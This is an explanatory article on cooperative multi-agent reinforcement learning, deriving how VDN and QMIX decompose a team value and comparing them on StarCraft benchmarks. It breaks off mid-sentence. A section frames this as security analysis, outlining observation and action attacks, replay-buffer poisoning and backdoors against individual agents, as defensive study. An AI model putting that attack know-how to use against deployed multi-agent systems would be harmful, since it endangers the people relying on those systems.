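# Value decomposition in VDN and QMIX, and attacks on individual agents

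## Teams that learn from one shared reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. The team receives a single reward, and agents get no individual scores. VDN (value decomposition networks) and QMIX are two of the best-known methods in the field. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, list self-driving cars, drones, network routing and energy distribution among the problems that naturally involve many agents. In most of these, an outsider could tamper with one agent, for example by feeding its sensor false readings or taking over its controller. The security question is how much damage one corrupted agent does to the whole team, and whether the way VDN and QMIX train agents increases or reduces that damage.

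### The formal problem

Most work in the field starts from the same formal object, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it has these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a state s, the true situation of the world at one moment, which the agents do not observe directly;
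- a set of actions for each agent. All agents choose at the same time, and their choices together form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a team reward R(s, a), one number for everybody;
- an observation o_i for each agent, its own partial and perhaps noisy view of the new state;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1.

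The team tries to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the setting that Samvelyan and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Because a single observation may leave out relevant information, an agent bases its choice on its history h_i, which is everything it has observed and done since the episode began. Its policy is the rule that turns this history into an action.

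The problem is much harder when each agent sees only part of its environment. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations and act for four steps, Amato's formula gives each agent 32,768 deterministic policies, so the pair has more than a billion combinations. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete in general, so in practice nobody solves problems of realistic size exactly, and every method discussed from here on is an approximation.

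### Q-learning with one agent

VDN and QMIX both grew out of Q-learning, a method for a single agent. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop: the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. Q-learning adds a table of numbers. The entry Q(h, a) is the agent's current estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a after history h and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

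Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the new history, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is 2, the best entry at the next step is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5:

Error: 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 7
New entry: 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5

In all but the smallest problems, a neural network replaces the table, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the square of that error. A recurrent layer carries a memory from step to step in place of the full history. The agent also keeps a replay buffer of past episodes so that it can learn from them more than once. An older copy of the network, called the target network, supplies the next-step values so that they don't shift with every weight update. During training, the agent sometimes takes random actions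 to explore. In the StarCraft experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, the share of random actions falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 steps.

### Why not treat the team as one agent?

Q-learning can be extended to a team by learning one Q-function over joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 10^5 = 100,000 joint actions, and a Q-table needs an entry for each of them at every joint history. A network with one output per joint action needs 100,000 outputs, and finding the best joint action means comparing them all. If each agent could instead choose from its own list, the team would compare only 5 × 10 = 50 numbers.

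A second obstacle is that a central Q-function needs the histories of all the agents as input. Once the agents are deployed without a fast and reliable link between them, none of them has all those histories, and more computing power would not solve this.

### Independent learners

The opposite approach is to let every agent run Q-learning alone. Each agent keeps its own Q_i(h_i, a_i), learns from the team reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This approach is simple and scales well, but it has two weaknesses.

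The first difficulty is that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Suppose two agents earn 10 if they go through the same door and 0 if they do not. While the second agent picks the left door 80 per cent of the time, going left is worth 8 to the first agent. If the second agent starts going left only 30 per cent of the time, the same action is worth 3, even though the first agent may have observed nothing new. Amato notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason, and that it is still an open question which assumptions would guarantee convergence. In early deep versions, each agent also drew different old episodes from its own replay buffer, and performance was worse than with no buffer.

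The other weakness is credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned the reward. If two units shoot an enemy while a third stands idle, and the kill brings the team 10 points, all three raise their estimate of the value of the action they just took. The idle unit wrongly learns that idling earns reward. Enough varied experience may correct this, but slowly when many agents act at once.

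Hysteretic Q-learning is one variant that softens these effects. It uses a larger learning rate when an outcome is better than expected than when it is worse, on the assumption that a bad outcome during training often comes from a teammate's exploration and is weak evidence about the agent's own action. This makes the agent over-optimistic when bad outcomes come from randomness in the environment.

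### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

The mildest form of this is parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, so experience from every agent improves the same weights. Agents can still behave differently because their histories differ, and designers often add an agent number to the input so that the agents can specialise.

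A stronger form is the central critic. Each agent has a policy network (the actor) that outputs action probabilities. During training, another network (the critic) uses information about the whole team to estimate how well it will do. These estimates guide the actors' updates, and the actors run without the critic at deployment. COMA, an early method of this type, used its critic to address the credit problem directly. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over one agent's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy, while holding the teammates' actions fixed. If the team's value is 12 when the agent shoots and 8 when it idles, and the agent does each half the time, the average is 10 and shooting gets a credit of +2.

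MAPPO, now the most widely used method with a central critic, drops that agent-by-agent comparison. It gives all agents the same advantage estimate and limits how much each update can change a policy. IPPO, a related method, gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's own history. Amato reports that the two usually perform about equally well. He also warns that under partial observation, the estimates of critics that take only the state as input can be arbitrarily wrong, because these critics ignore what the agents do not know. Standard IPPO also shares parameters among the agents, so it is not a pure case of independent learning, and comparisons that treat it as one should mention this.

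VDN and QMIX address the credit problem differently, by computing the team's joint value (Q_tot) from a separate utility (Q_i) for each agent.

### SMAC and the map 2s3z

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. It consists of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each allied unit is one agent, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy.

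On the map 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. An agent can move in four directions, stop, attack one of the five enemies or, once dead, do nothing. That makes 11 actions per agent and 161,051 joint actions for the team. Agents can observe units within a distance of 9 and attack within a distance of 6. For each unit in sight, an agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type, and for allies also the last action. Teammates that are out of sight or dead don't appear in the observation, so an agent can't tell the two cases apart. The central state, which holds data on all units, is available only in training.

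All agents receive the same reward. According to *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), this reward is the damage done to the enemy at each step, plus 10 for every enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. The usual measure of success is the test win rate, the share of battles won when the agents stop exploring and always take the action they rate highest.

In the original experiments, QMIX won more than 95 per cent of battles on all five easy maps, while independent Q-learning and COMA did badly on four of them. The hard map bane_vs_bane, with 24 units a side, was an exception. Independent Q-learning easily found a winning strategy there, while the other methods struggled. By 2022, however, several methods had near-perfect scores on most maps, and independent learners were among the strong ones, according to *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022).

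Ellis and colleagues also trained MAPPO agents that received only the time step and their own agent number, with no information about the battle. On 2s3z, these blind agents did as well as agents with normal sight. The starting positions never change and the battle unfolds in much the same way each time, so a memorised sequence of moves is enough. But on the corridor map, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, the blind agents learned nothing useful. Ellis and colleagues could also predict QMIX's learned team value to within 10 per cent from the time step alone in all but two of the scenarios they examined.

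An ordinary agent on 2s3z uses its observations, so false ones can still mislead it. But in security experiments on this map, a defence could score very well by teaching agents to ignore their observations, and it would be worthless on a task where they need them. Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2, which randomises teams and starting positions so that memorised action sequences no longer work.

### Where an attacker can get in

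An attacker can interfere at three points. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the input to the victim's network but not the network itself, so the agent picks an action suited to a situation that does not exist. Experimenters usually limit the size of the change so that it could pass for noise. SMAC scales every feature by its maximum, so a change of 0.05 in the health feature is 5 per cent of full health. If the agent has a recurrent memory, one false observation can also affect its later choices.

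In an action attack, the attacker chooses the victim's actions. This is at least as powerful as an observation attack on the same victim over the same steps, because the attacker can directly choose any action that a false observation could provoke. The attacker is still limited to actions the environment allows. In SMAC, units can attack only enemies, so a Zealot under the attacker's control cannot attack its own side, though it can hold back or wander off.

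The third point is training, where poisoning corrupts the observations, actions or rewards from which the agents learn, so that they learn badly. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning in which the agents behave normally until a signal chosen by the attacker appears. The replay buffer stores poisoned episodes, so training can reuse them many times. With the settings of Samvelyan and colleagues (a buffer of 5,000 episodes, with 32 drawn at random after each new one), a poisoned episode enters about 32 updates on average before it drops out.

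Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and can calculate which small change to the input does the most harm. A black-box attacker without this access must work from the agent's visible behaviour, or train a substitute network and hope that attacks on it also work on the victim. Under parameter sharing, an attacker who copies one agent's network has copied the whole team's. The copy lacks the critic or other component that combined the agents during training, because a deployed agent does not need it. The attacker can therefore learn from the copy what the agent prefers, but not what would hurt the team most.

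### Measuring the damage

Clean performance is the win rate with no attacker present, and performance under attack is the win rate with one. A report needs both, because a team that falls from 95 to 40 per cent and one that falls from 45 to 40 perform equally well under attack, although the first has lost much more and the second was already weak. A useful third figure is the win rate when one unit stands still. Losing one of five units on 2s3z lowers the win rate whatever the training method, so only the damage beyond that is evidence of a clever attack.

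Small differences in win rate may also be noise. Samvelyan and colleagues evaluate on 32 battles at a time. If the true win rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a defence that appears to recover five points in one such test may have had no effect.

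## How VDN and QMIX learn a joint value

VDN and QMIX train a team's agents as parts of one larger network. Each agent has its own network, which estimates a utility for each action from what the agent has observed and done. A mixer then combines the utilities of the chosen actions into the joint value Q_tot. The learning algorithm compares Q_tot with the team reward plus an estimate of the rewards still to come, and sends the error back through the mixer to update every agent's weights. VDN's mixer adds the utilities, while QMIX's is a small neural network whose weights depend on the state of the whole environment.

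### The agent networks

The agent networks can be identical in the two methods. In the SMAC experiments in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), each network receives the agent's current observation, previous action and agent number at every step. The network needs the previous action because exploration sometimes overrides the highest-rated choice, and the memory should record what the agent did. A recurrent layer combines this input with a memory of 64 numbers carried over from the previous step, and an output layer produces one utility per action.

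On 2s3z, each agent has 11 utilities. The game also lists the currently legal actions, which exclude attacks on enemies out of range. Unless it is exploring, the agent takes the legal action with the highest utility.

### VDN adds the utilities

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN. They assume that the joint value is roughly a sum of terms, each of which depends on one agent only:

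Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Here h stands for the histories of all the agents together. Nothing in the training data says what any single term should be, because the only signal is the team reward r. The algorithm therefore sets a target for the whole sum:

y = r + γ [ max Q_1⁻(h_1′, a_1′) + … + max Q_n⁻(h_n′, a_n′) ]

The superscript minus marks the target network. The difference δ = y − Q_tot is the temporal-difference error, so called because it compares two estimates made one step apart, and the loss is its square, L = δ². Holding the target fixed and applying the chain rule gives the gradient for the weights θ_i of agent i:

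∂L/∂θ_i = −2 δ · ∂Q_i/∂θ_i

The factor δ is the same for every agent, while the other factor depends only on agent i's own history and action. If the team does better than the sum predicted, every agent raises the utility of the action it just took.

At first, VDN credits an idle unit for a teammate's kill, just as independent learning does. Its advantage appears over many updates. In a one-step task where the team earns 10 if agent 1 shoots and 0 if it idles, whatever agent 2 does, Q_1(shoot) eventually settles about 10 above Q_1(idle). The sum then predicts the reward correctly, δ falls to zero, and agent 2's utilities stop changing. If agent 2 learned independently, rewards of 10 and 0 that its own actions can't explain would keep pushing its estimates up and down. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) states more generally that VDN credits an agent according to how well its situation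 and action predict the team's return.

Sunehag and colleagues examined the utilities their networks learned in Fetch, a grid world in which two agents carry items back to a drop point. The team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and the reward does not indicate which agent earned it. The learned utilities still mostly separated the two agents' contributions. In one highlighted moment, agent 2's utility rose sharply just before that agent made a delivery.

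In VDN, the differences between an agent's utilities for its own actions are informative, but the level of those utilities means little by itself. Adding 5 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's changes neither Q_tot nor the agents' choices. For this reason, Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that each Q_i is strictly a utility and doesn't estimate any particular return. An agent whose best action scores 8 is not necessarily more important to the team than one whose best action scores 3.

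### QMIX computes its mixer from the state

A plain sum counts each agent's utility at the same rate in every situation. It also makes no use of the global state. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, kept the idea of separate agent networks and replaced the sum with a network that has one hidden layer. With 32 hidden units, as in their StarCraft experiments, the calculation is:

x_j = w_1j Q_1 + w_2j Q_2 + … + w_nj Q_n + b_j, for j = 1, …, 32

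Q_tot = v_1 φ(x_1) + v_2 φ(x_2) + … + v_32 φ(x_32) + c

The function φ is the exponential linear unit, or ELU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into e^x − 1, which approaches −1 as x becomes more negative.

QMIX computes the weights w and v and the biases b and c at every step, whereas in an ordinary network they would be fixed after training. It computes them from the global state s using hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network. For the five agents of 2s3z, the hypernetworks produce 160 weights and 32 biases for the hidden layer, then 32 weights and one bias for the output, or 225 numbers per step. The 2018 design used a single linear layer to generate each set of weights, and the 2020 version used two layers.

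Each hypernetwork that produces weights ends with an absolute value, which makes w and v non-negative. The biases can have either sign. The final bias, c, can lower the joint value of every joint action in a state, for instance when the team is badly outnumbered, without changing how any agent's actions rank.

Hypernetworks let the state raise or lower the joint value. A simpler design would feed the state into the mixer alongside the utilities, but the non-negative weights would then apply to the state as well. Q_tot could only rise with each state feature, so more enemy health would have to mean a higher expected reward. The sign constraint also explains why QMIX uses ELU instead of the more common ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and a negative utility multiplied by non-negative weights tends to stay negative. As Rashid and colleagues explain in the 2020 article, the hidden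 units could then all output zero, and no gradient would reach any agent.

Differentiating the two formulas gives the mixer slope of agent i, written k_i:

k_i = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = v_1 φ′(x_1) w_i1 + … + v_32 φ′(x_32) w_i32

The weights are non-negative and the slope φ′ of the ELU is positive everywhere, so k_i ≥ 0 for every agent. This is the monotonicity condition, meaning that raising one agent's utility while the others stay fixed never lowers the joint value.

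Both QMIX papers say that a wide enough mixer can approximate any monotonic function. That claim seems too strong for a mixer made of ELU units. The ELU's slope never decreases as its input grows, so in a given state k_i can rise or stay level when a teammate's utility rises, but it can't fall. The mixer therefore can't represent a payoff in which a second helper adds less than the first.

### Why each agent can choose alone

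A deployed agent has only its own utilities to go by. For the team to act on the joint value, the action with the highest utility for each agent must be that agent's part of the best joint action. Amato credits Son and colleagues, who published in 2019, with formalising this condition as Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

The argmax is the action at which the maximum occurs. Monotonicity implies IGM, and the proof is short. Let f be the mixer at the current state, q_i the utility of any action that agent i might take, and m_i the highest utility agent i has. Every q_i is at most m_i, and f never decreases in any of its inputs. Replacing the inputs one at a time therefore gives

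f(q_1, q_2, …, q_n) ≤ f(m_1, q_2, …, q_n) ≤ f(m_1, m_2, …, q_n) ≤ … ≤ f(m_1, m_2, …, m_n)

The expression on the far left is the joint value of any joint action. The one on the far right is the joint value when every agent takes its own best action, so no joint action has a higher value. VDN is the special case in which every slope is 1.

The argument works for any state s, so an agent need not know the state to choose its action. If k_i stays at zero over the whole range of agent i's utilities, all of that agent's actions give the same Q_tot, so its highest-rated action ties with the others. The converse of the theorem is false, as the 2018 paper notes, because some joint values satisfy IGM without being monotonic. QMIX cannot represent those values exactly. IGM also concerns only the learned joint value, so if that value ranks the wrong joint action highest, the agents will choose that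 action.

### What this saves

Every training target contains a maximum over next-step joint actions. With a general joint Q-function, the algorithm would have to compare |A|^n joint actions, where n is the number of agents and |A| is the number of actions per agent. With IGM, it finds each agent's best action separately and then runs the mixer once, so it compares n × |A| utilities.

| Map | Agents | Actions per agent | Utilities compared | Joint actions |
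|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 11 | 55 | 161,051 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 36 | 972 | about 10^42 |

On the second map, 27 Marines fight 30. There are too many joint actions for any computer to list, but finding the best one under a monotonic mixer takes fewer than a thousand comparisons.

### One update in numbers

Suppose two agents have just taken actions with utilities Q_1 = 4 and Q_2 = 3. The team receives a reward of 2, γ is 0.9, and at the next step the agents' highest target-network utilities are 6 and 4. VDN computes:

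Joint value: 4 + 3 = 7
Target: 2 + 0.9 × (6 + 4) = 11
Error: δ = 11 − 7 = 4

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the two utilities as table entries that training adjusts directly, with a learning rate of 0.05. Each entry moves by 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4, so Q_1 becomes 4.4 and Q_2 becomes 3.4.

This QMIX example uses the same utilities and a mixer with two hidden units. The hypernetwork outputs −1 and 0.5 as agent 1's weights into those units, and 0.1 and −0.15 as agent 2's. Taking absolute values turns these into 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. Both output weights are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and the final bias is 0.25.

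First hidden unit: 1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.3
Second hidden unit: 0.5 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.45
Joint value: 4.3 + 2.45 + 0.25 = 7

Both hidden values are positive, so the ELU leaves them alone, and the slopes are k_1 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and k_2 = 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. If the target mixer also values the next step at 10, the target is again 11 and the error is again 4. This time the gradient for agent i contains its slope:

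∂L/∂θ_i = −2 δ · k_i · ∂Q_i/∂θ_i

Q_1 rises by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and Q_2 by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The same error changes Q_1 six times as much as Q_2 because the mixer's slope at this state is six times as large for agent 1's utility. An agent learns nothing from a step where its slope is zero.

Two independent learners with these numbers would each compute an error from the full reward and their own estimates. Agent 1's error would be 2 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 3.4, and agent 2's would be 2 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 2.6. Under VDN, both agents learn from a shared error that depends on both agents' estimates. If agent 2's best next-step utility were mistakenly 14 instead of 4, the shared error would be 13, and agent 1's utility would rise by 1.3 instead of 0.4. Corrupted data from one agent can therefore affect its teammates' weights.

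With neural networks, the update changes weights instead of table entries, so it also shifts utilities for other histories and actions. In QMIX, it changes the hypernetworks too. Rashid and colleagues share one set of agent weights across the team, so the gradients from all the agents are summed in those weights. They take one gradient step after each new battle and refresh the target networks every 200 battles.

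### What is left after training

After training, the agents no longer need the mixer, the hypernetworks, the target networks, the replay buffer or the global state. Each agent keeps its own recurrent network and takes the action with the highest utility.

Once deployed, an agent trained with VDN, one trained with QMIX and one trained alone can therefore have the same structure and the same number of weights. Any differences between them under attack must come from the values of those weights, since no mixer is present to dampen or spread the effects of a bad choice.

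### The original comparisons with independent Q-learning

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN, which is older than SMAC, on seven two-player grid-world tasks, with ten training runs for each type of agent. It did much better than both independent learners and a single central learner. In the hardest version of Fetch, where the agents must share one narrow corridor, VDN without shared weights suffered from the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful, and the other stops acting because its exploration lowers the team's reward. VDN with shared weights and an agent identifier solved the task.

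The first QMIX paper used six StarCraft II maps that predate the SMAC release, against the game's medium-difficulty opponent. Independent Q-learning did not learn to win consistently on any of them. It first learned to simply attack the first visible enemy, but lost this habit as exploration made the units wander, and never relearned it. VDN lost the habit too, but learned to combine movement with firing. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, VDN's units ran to the left and then shot at whatever came into range. QMIX's Stalkers fired from a safe distance, relying on its Zealots to block the enemy Zealots.

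The 2020 article repeated the comparison on the 14 SMAC maps with the opponent set to "very difficult". The figures below are median win rates in per cent.

| Map | Difficulty | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | easy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2s3z | easy | 75 | 97 | 99 |
| 3s5z | easy | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 1c3s5z | easy | 21 | 91 | 97 |
| 10m_vs_11m | easy | 34 | 97 | 97 |
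| 2c_vs_64zg | hard | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| bane_vs_bane | hard | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 5m_vs_6m | hard | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | hard | 45 | 91 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | super hard | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | super hard | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 27m_vs_30m | super hard | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| MMM2 | super hard | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| corridor | super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the maps, the median win rate was about 31 per cent for independent Q-learning, 53 for VDN and 65 for QMIX. These averages use the best median on each map from any test in the last 250,000 training steps, which slightly overstates the performance of all three methods. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from three maps (2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2), and VDN was ahead on two others. On 2s3z, a hand-written script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy won 90 per cent of its battles, more than independent Q-learning did.

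All three methods used the same agent network and shared its weights across the team, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mixer. However, weight sharing also meant that the "independent" learners trained one network on their pooled experience.

### Where QMIX's lead came from

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues attributed QMIX's advantage to its use of the global state and its non-linear mixing. Two years later, they examined the mixers trained on SMAC and found them nearly linear. On 2c_vs_64zg, Q_tot was close to a weighted sum of the utilities at almost every step and became visibly non-linear only towards the end of the battle. On 3s5z, the function looked linear throughout.

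They then trained simplified versions of QMIX on three maps. VDN with a state-dependent bias added to the sum did better than plain VDN and worse than QMIX. A single linear layer, with weights computed from the state, matched QMIX on 3s5z but did worse on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. Two linear layers with no ELU between them closed nearly all of that gap. Two linear layers in a row can represent exactly the same functions as one, so the improvement comes from gradient descent finding a good solution faster. A separate regression test on random data showed the same speed-up.

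Much of QMIX's lead on these maps therefore comes from easier optimisation rather than a richer joint value. The mixer's near-linearity is convenient for studying attacks. Its slopes are almost constant in a given state, so one number per agent describes fairly well how much weight the learned joint value gives that agent.

### How the ranking has held up

One result in the 2020 article already suggested that the ranking depended on implementation. Adding one layer to VDN's agent networks raised its win rate on MMM2 considerably, though still not to QMIX's level. By 2022, Ellis and colleagues had found that independent learners were among the strong methods on these maps, so the 2020 gap is poor evidence that agents need a mixer to win there.

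It doesn't follow that independent Q-learning would have caught up with more tuning, since independent learners also include IPPO, which does not use Q-learning. The tests with blind agents are another reason for caution, because win rates from before SMACv2 are weak evidence of how well any of these methods coordinates agents that must react to what they observe.

Amato's 2024 survey describes VDN as a common baseline that can perform poorly compared with more sophisticated methods. It lists MAPPO and QPLEX among the more recent and more widely used of these. QPLEX builds on QMIX by splitting each utility into a value for the situation and an advantage for the action, and it can in principle represent every joint value that satisfies IGM.

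### Mixers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often uses a QMIX-style mixer as one component of a larger system. In *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide value decomposition methods into two families. Methods such as VDN and QMIX restrict the mixer, which makes them quick to train but limits what they can represent. Methods such as QPLEX and weighted QMIX restrict the joint value less but train more slowly. Wang and colleagues run one method from each family side by side. Their system picks which one acts by a random draw that favours the higher estimated value. Both methods learn from the resulting experience, and a penalty keeps their utilities from drifting too far apart.

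Mixers are also used in critics. The 2020 QMIX article mentions FacMADDPG, in which a factored joint value of this kind guides separate policy networks. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, study such a design in offline learning, where agents train on a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment. They report that earlier offline work mostly used VDN or a fully central critic because non-linear mixers had a reputation for instability.

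Their own test supports that reputation. On expert recordings from a task called 2ant, separate critics and VDN settled at stable values, while the monotonic mixer's joint value grew exponentially and its loss rose by several orders of magnitude. They attribute this to the mixer multiplying the agents' errors by its slopes, which feeds enlarged errors into the next target. According to their derivation, this happens when γ times the overall size of the slopes exceeds 1. The derivation looks incomplete, though, so the measured divergence is stronger evidence than the formula. VDN's two slopes of 1 have a combined size of √2 by the usual measure, so VDN also exceeds the limit for any γ above about 0.71, yet it stayed stable.

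Lee and colleagues stop the growth by rescaling the joint value in both the critic's and the policies' updates, so that the size of an update no longer depends on the size of Q_tot. With this change, non-linear mixers trained stably and performed well in their offline experiments on continuous and discrete control tasks, and training remained stable when the agents went on to learn online.

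## Where the learned joint value is wrong

VDN's sum can represent a team's payoffs exactly only if switching one agent from one action to another changes the payoff by the same amount whatever its teammates do. With QMIX's monotonic mixer, the size of the change may depend on the teammates' actions, but its direction may not. When a task breaks these conditions, training still produces a joint value, but it is only the closest fit that the mixer and optimiser reach. Errors in that fit do little harm as long as the best joint action still has the highest learned value and every agent plays its part in it. They matter more when one agent misbehaves, because the team then reaches joint actions for which the fit may be poor.

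Partial observation adds to the problem. Rashid and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to distinguish two states with different best actions. Its utilities then rank the actions wrongly in one of the states, and a monotonic mixer can't correct the ranking.

### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues devised a small game to show what VDN loses by adding. Agent 1 first chooses one of two branches, and agent 2's first move has no effect. Both agents then choose A or B, and the team gets its reward. In one branch, every joint action pays 7. The other branch has these payoffs:

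| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter this second branch and play B twice, for a reward of 8.

Moving from A to B gains agent 1 one point if agent 2 plays A and seven points if agent 2 plays B. A sum has room for only one number here, and the least-squares fit uses the average, 4. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, each fitted value is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average:

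Both play A: 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5
One plays A, the other B: 0.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.5
Both play B: 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5

VDN still ranks the right joint action first within this branch, but it values that action at 6.5. Q-learning passes the 6.5 back to the first step, so VDN picks the other branch, which gives 7.

Rashid and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic by training both methods for 5,000 episodes with entirely random actions, so that only the mixer could limit the result. VDN learned 6.51 for the joint action worth 8. At the first step, it valued the branch worth 7 at 6.94 and the branch worth 8 at about 6.35, so its team took the first. QMIX learned the exact payoffs of the four joint actions in the better branch, 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 8.00, and its team earned 8. In randomly generated one-step games with two to four agents, QMIX's estimate of the best payoff was again much more accurate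 than VDN's.

However, VDN's mistake happens to protect its team. Suppose an attacker takes over agent 2 after the first step. In the branch QMIX chose, the attacker can play A and cut the reward from 8 to 1. In the branch VDN chose, the reward is 7 whatever agent 2 does. If this attack happens with probability p, the QMIX team earns 8 − 7p on average, which is more than the VDN team's 7 only if p is less than 1/7.

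That protection depends on these particular payoffs. If they were 0, 7, 7 and 8 instead, either agent could do nearly the whole job alone, and the best-fitting sum of per-agent values would be 1.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5. VDN would then prefer this branch to a safe one worth 9, and its team would earn less and be more exposed to a failed teammate. QMIX would do no better. Its mixer can't represent a second helper adding less than the first, so its closest fit to these payoffs is the same sum.

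In the original game, losing one agent from the best joint action lowers the payoff by 7 points, and in the altered game it lowers the payoff by 1. In the fitted sum, the drop is 4 points for both games.

### A game with one good corner

QMIX also gets joint values wrong when an agent's best action depends on what its teammate is doing at the same moment, though this can be harmless. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose A or B. The payoff is 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they choose differently, so each agent does better by matching its teammate. The closest monotonic fit assigns 1.33 to the three lower payoffs and 8 to the highest, so the team still finds the best joint action and values it correctly.

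A harder case comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team gets 8 points if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When all nine joint actions are equally common, the best additive fit gives these outcomes values of about −6.2, −4.9 and −3.6 respectively, so the best joint action gets the lowest value.

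Son and colleagues trained both methods for 20,000 steps of random play. VDN valued the corner at −5.42, again the lowest of the nine, and its agents settled on a joint action that pays 0. QMIX valued both the corner and the cells that pay −12 at −8.08, and the cells that pay 0 at about 0. The mixer had merged the corner's 8 and the four −12s into a single level, and their average is −8. *Modeling the Interaction between Agents in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly identical numbers for QMIX on the same game.

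Both papers attribute this result to QMIX's structure, but a monotonic mixer can fit this game better. It can give the corner its true value of 8 and every other cell −6, for a total squared error of 288, against 320 for the fit QMIX reached. QMIX probably missed this better fit because, early in training, A earns −5.3 on average with a teammate playing at random, while B and C earn −4. Once the utilities rank A last, small gradient steps improve the fit within that ranking and cannot easily reverse it.

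With other payoffs, the mixer itself causes the wrong choice. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes two of the zeros so that the payoff is 3 when both agents play B and 5 when both play C. The closest monotonic fit then values the corner at −8 and picks the joint action worth 5. Its mean squared error is 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best fit that ranks the corner highest, so further optimisation would push QMIX towards the wrong joint action.

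### Training data rarely contain one bad agent

Random play is useful for testing mixers, but real training soon moves away from it. With the SMAC settings described earlier, exploration falls until each agent independently picks a random action 5 per cent of the time. If all 11 actions on 2s3z are legal, an agent then takes its top-rated action about 95.5 per cent of the time, and all five agents do so together on 79 per cent of steps. A given agent takes a given lower-rated action, while its four teammates take their top-rated ones, on about one step in 265. The chance that this agent takes any lower-rated action on each of ten steps in a row is about 4 in 10^14.

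Early exploration doesn't supply the missing training data. All five units act at random then, so the network learns little about four competent units playing alongside one saboteur. The replay buffer also discards those episodes as newer ones arrive.

The training data affect the fit as well as its precision. When a mixer can't match every payoff, it matches the common joint actions at the expense of the rare ones. For a one-step game with two agents that explore separately, the best additive fit is

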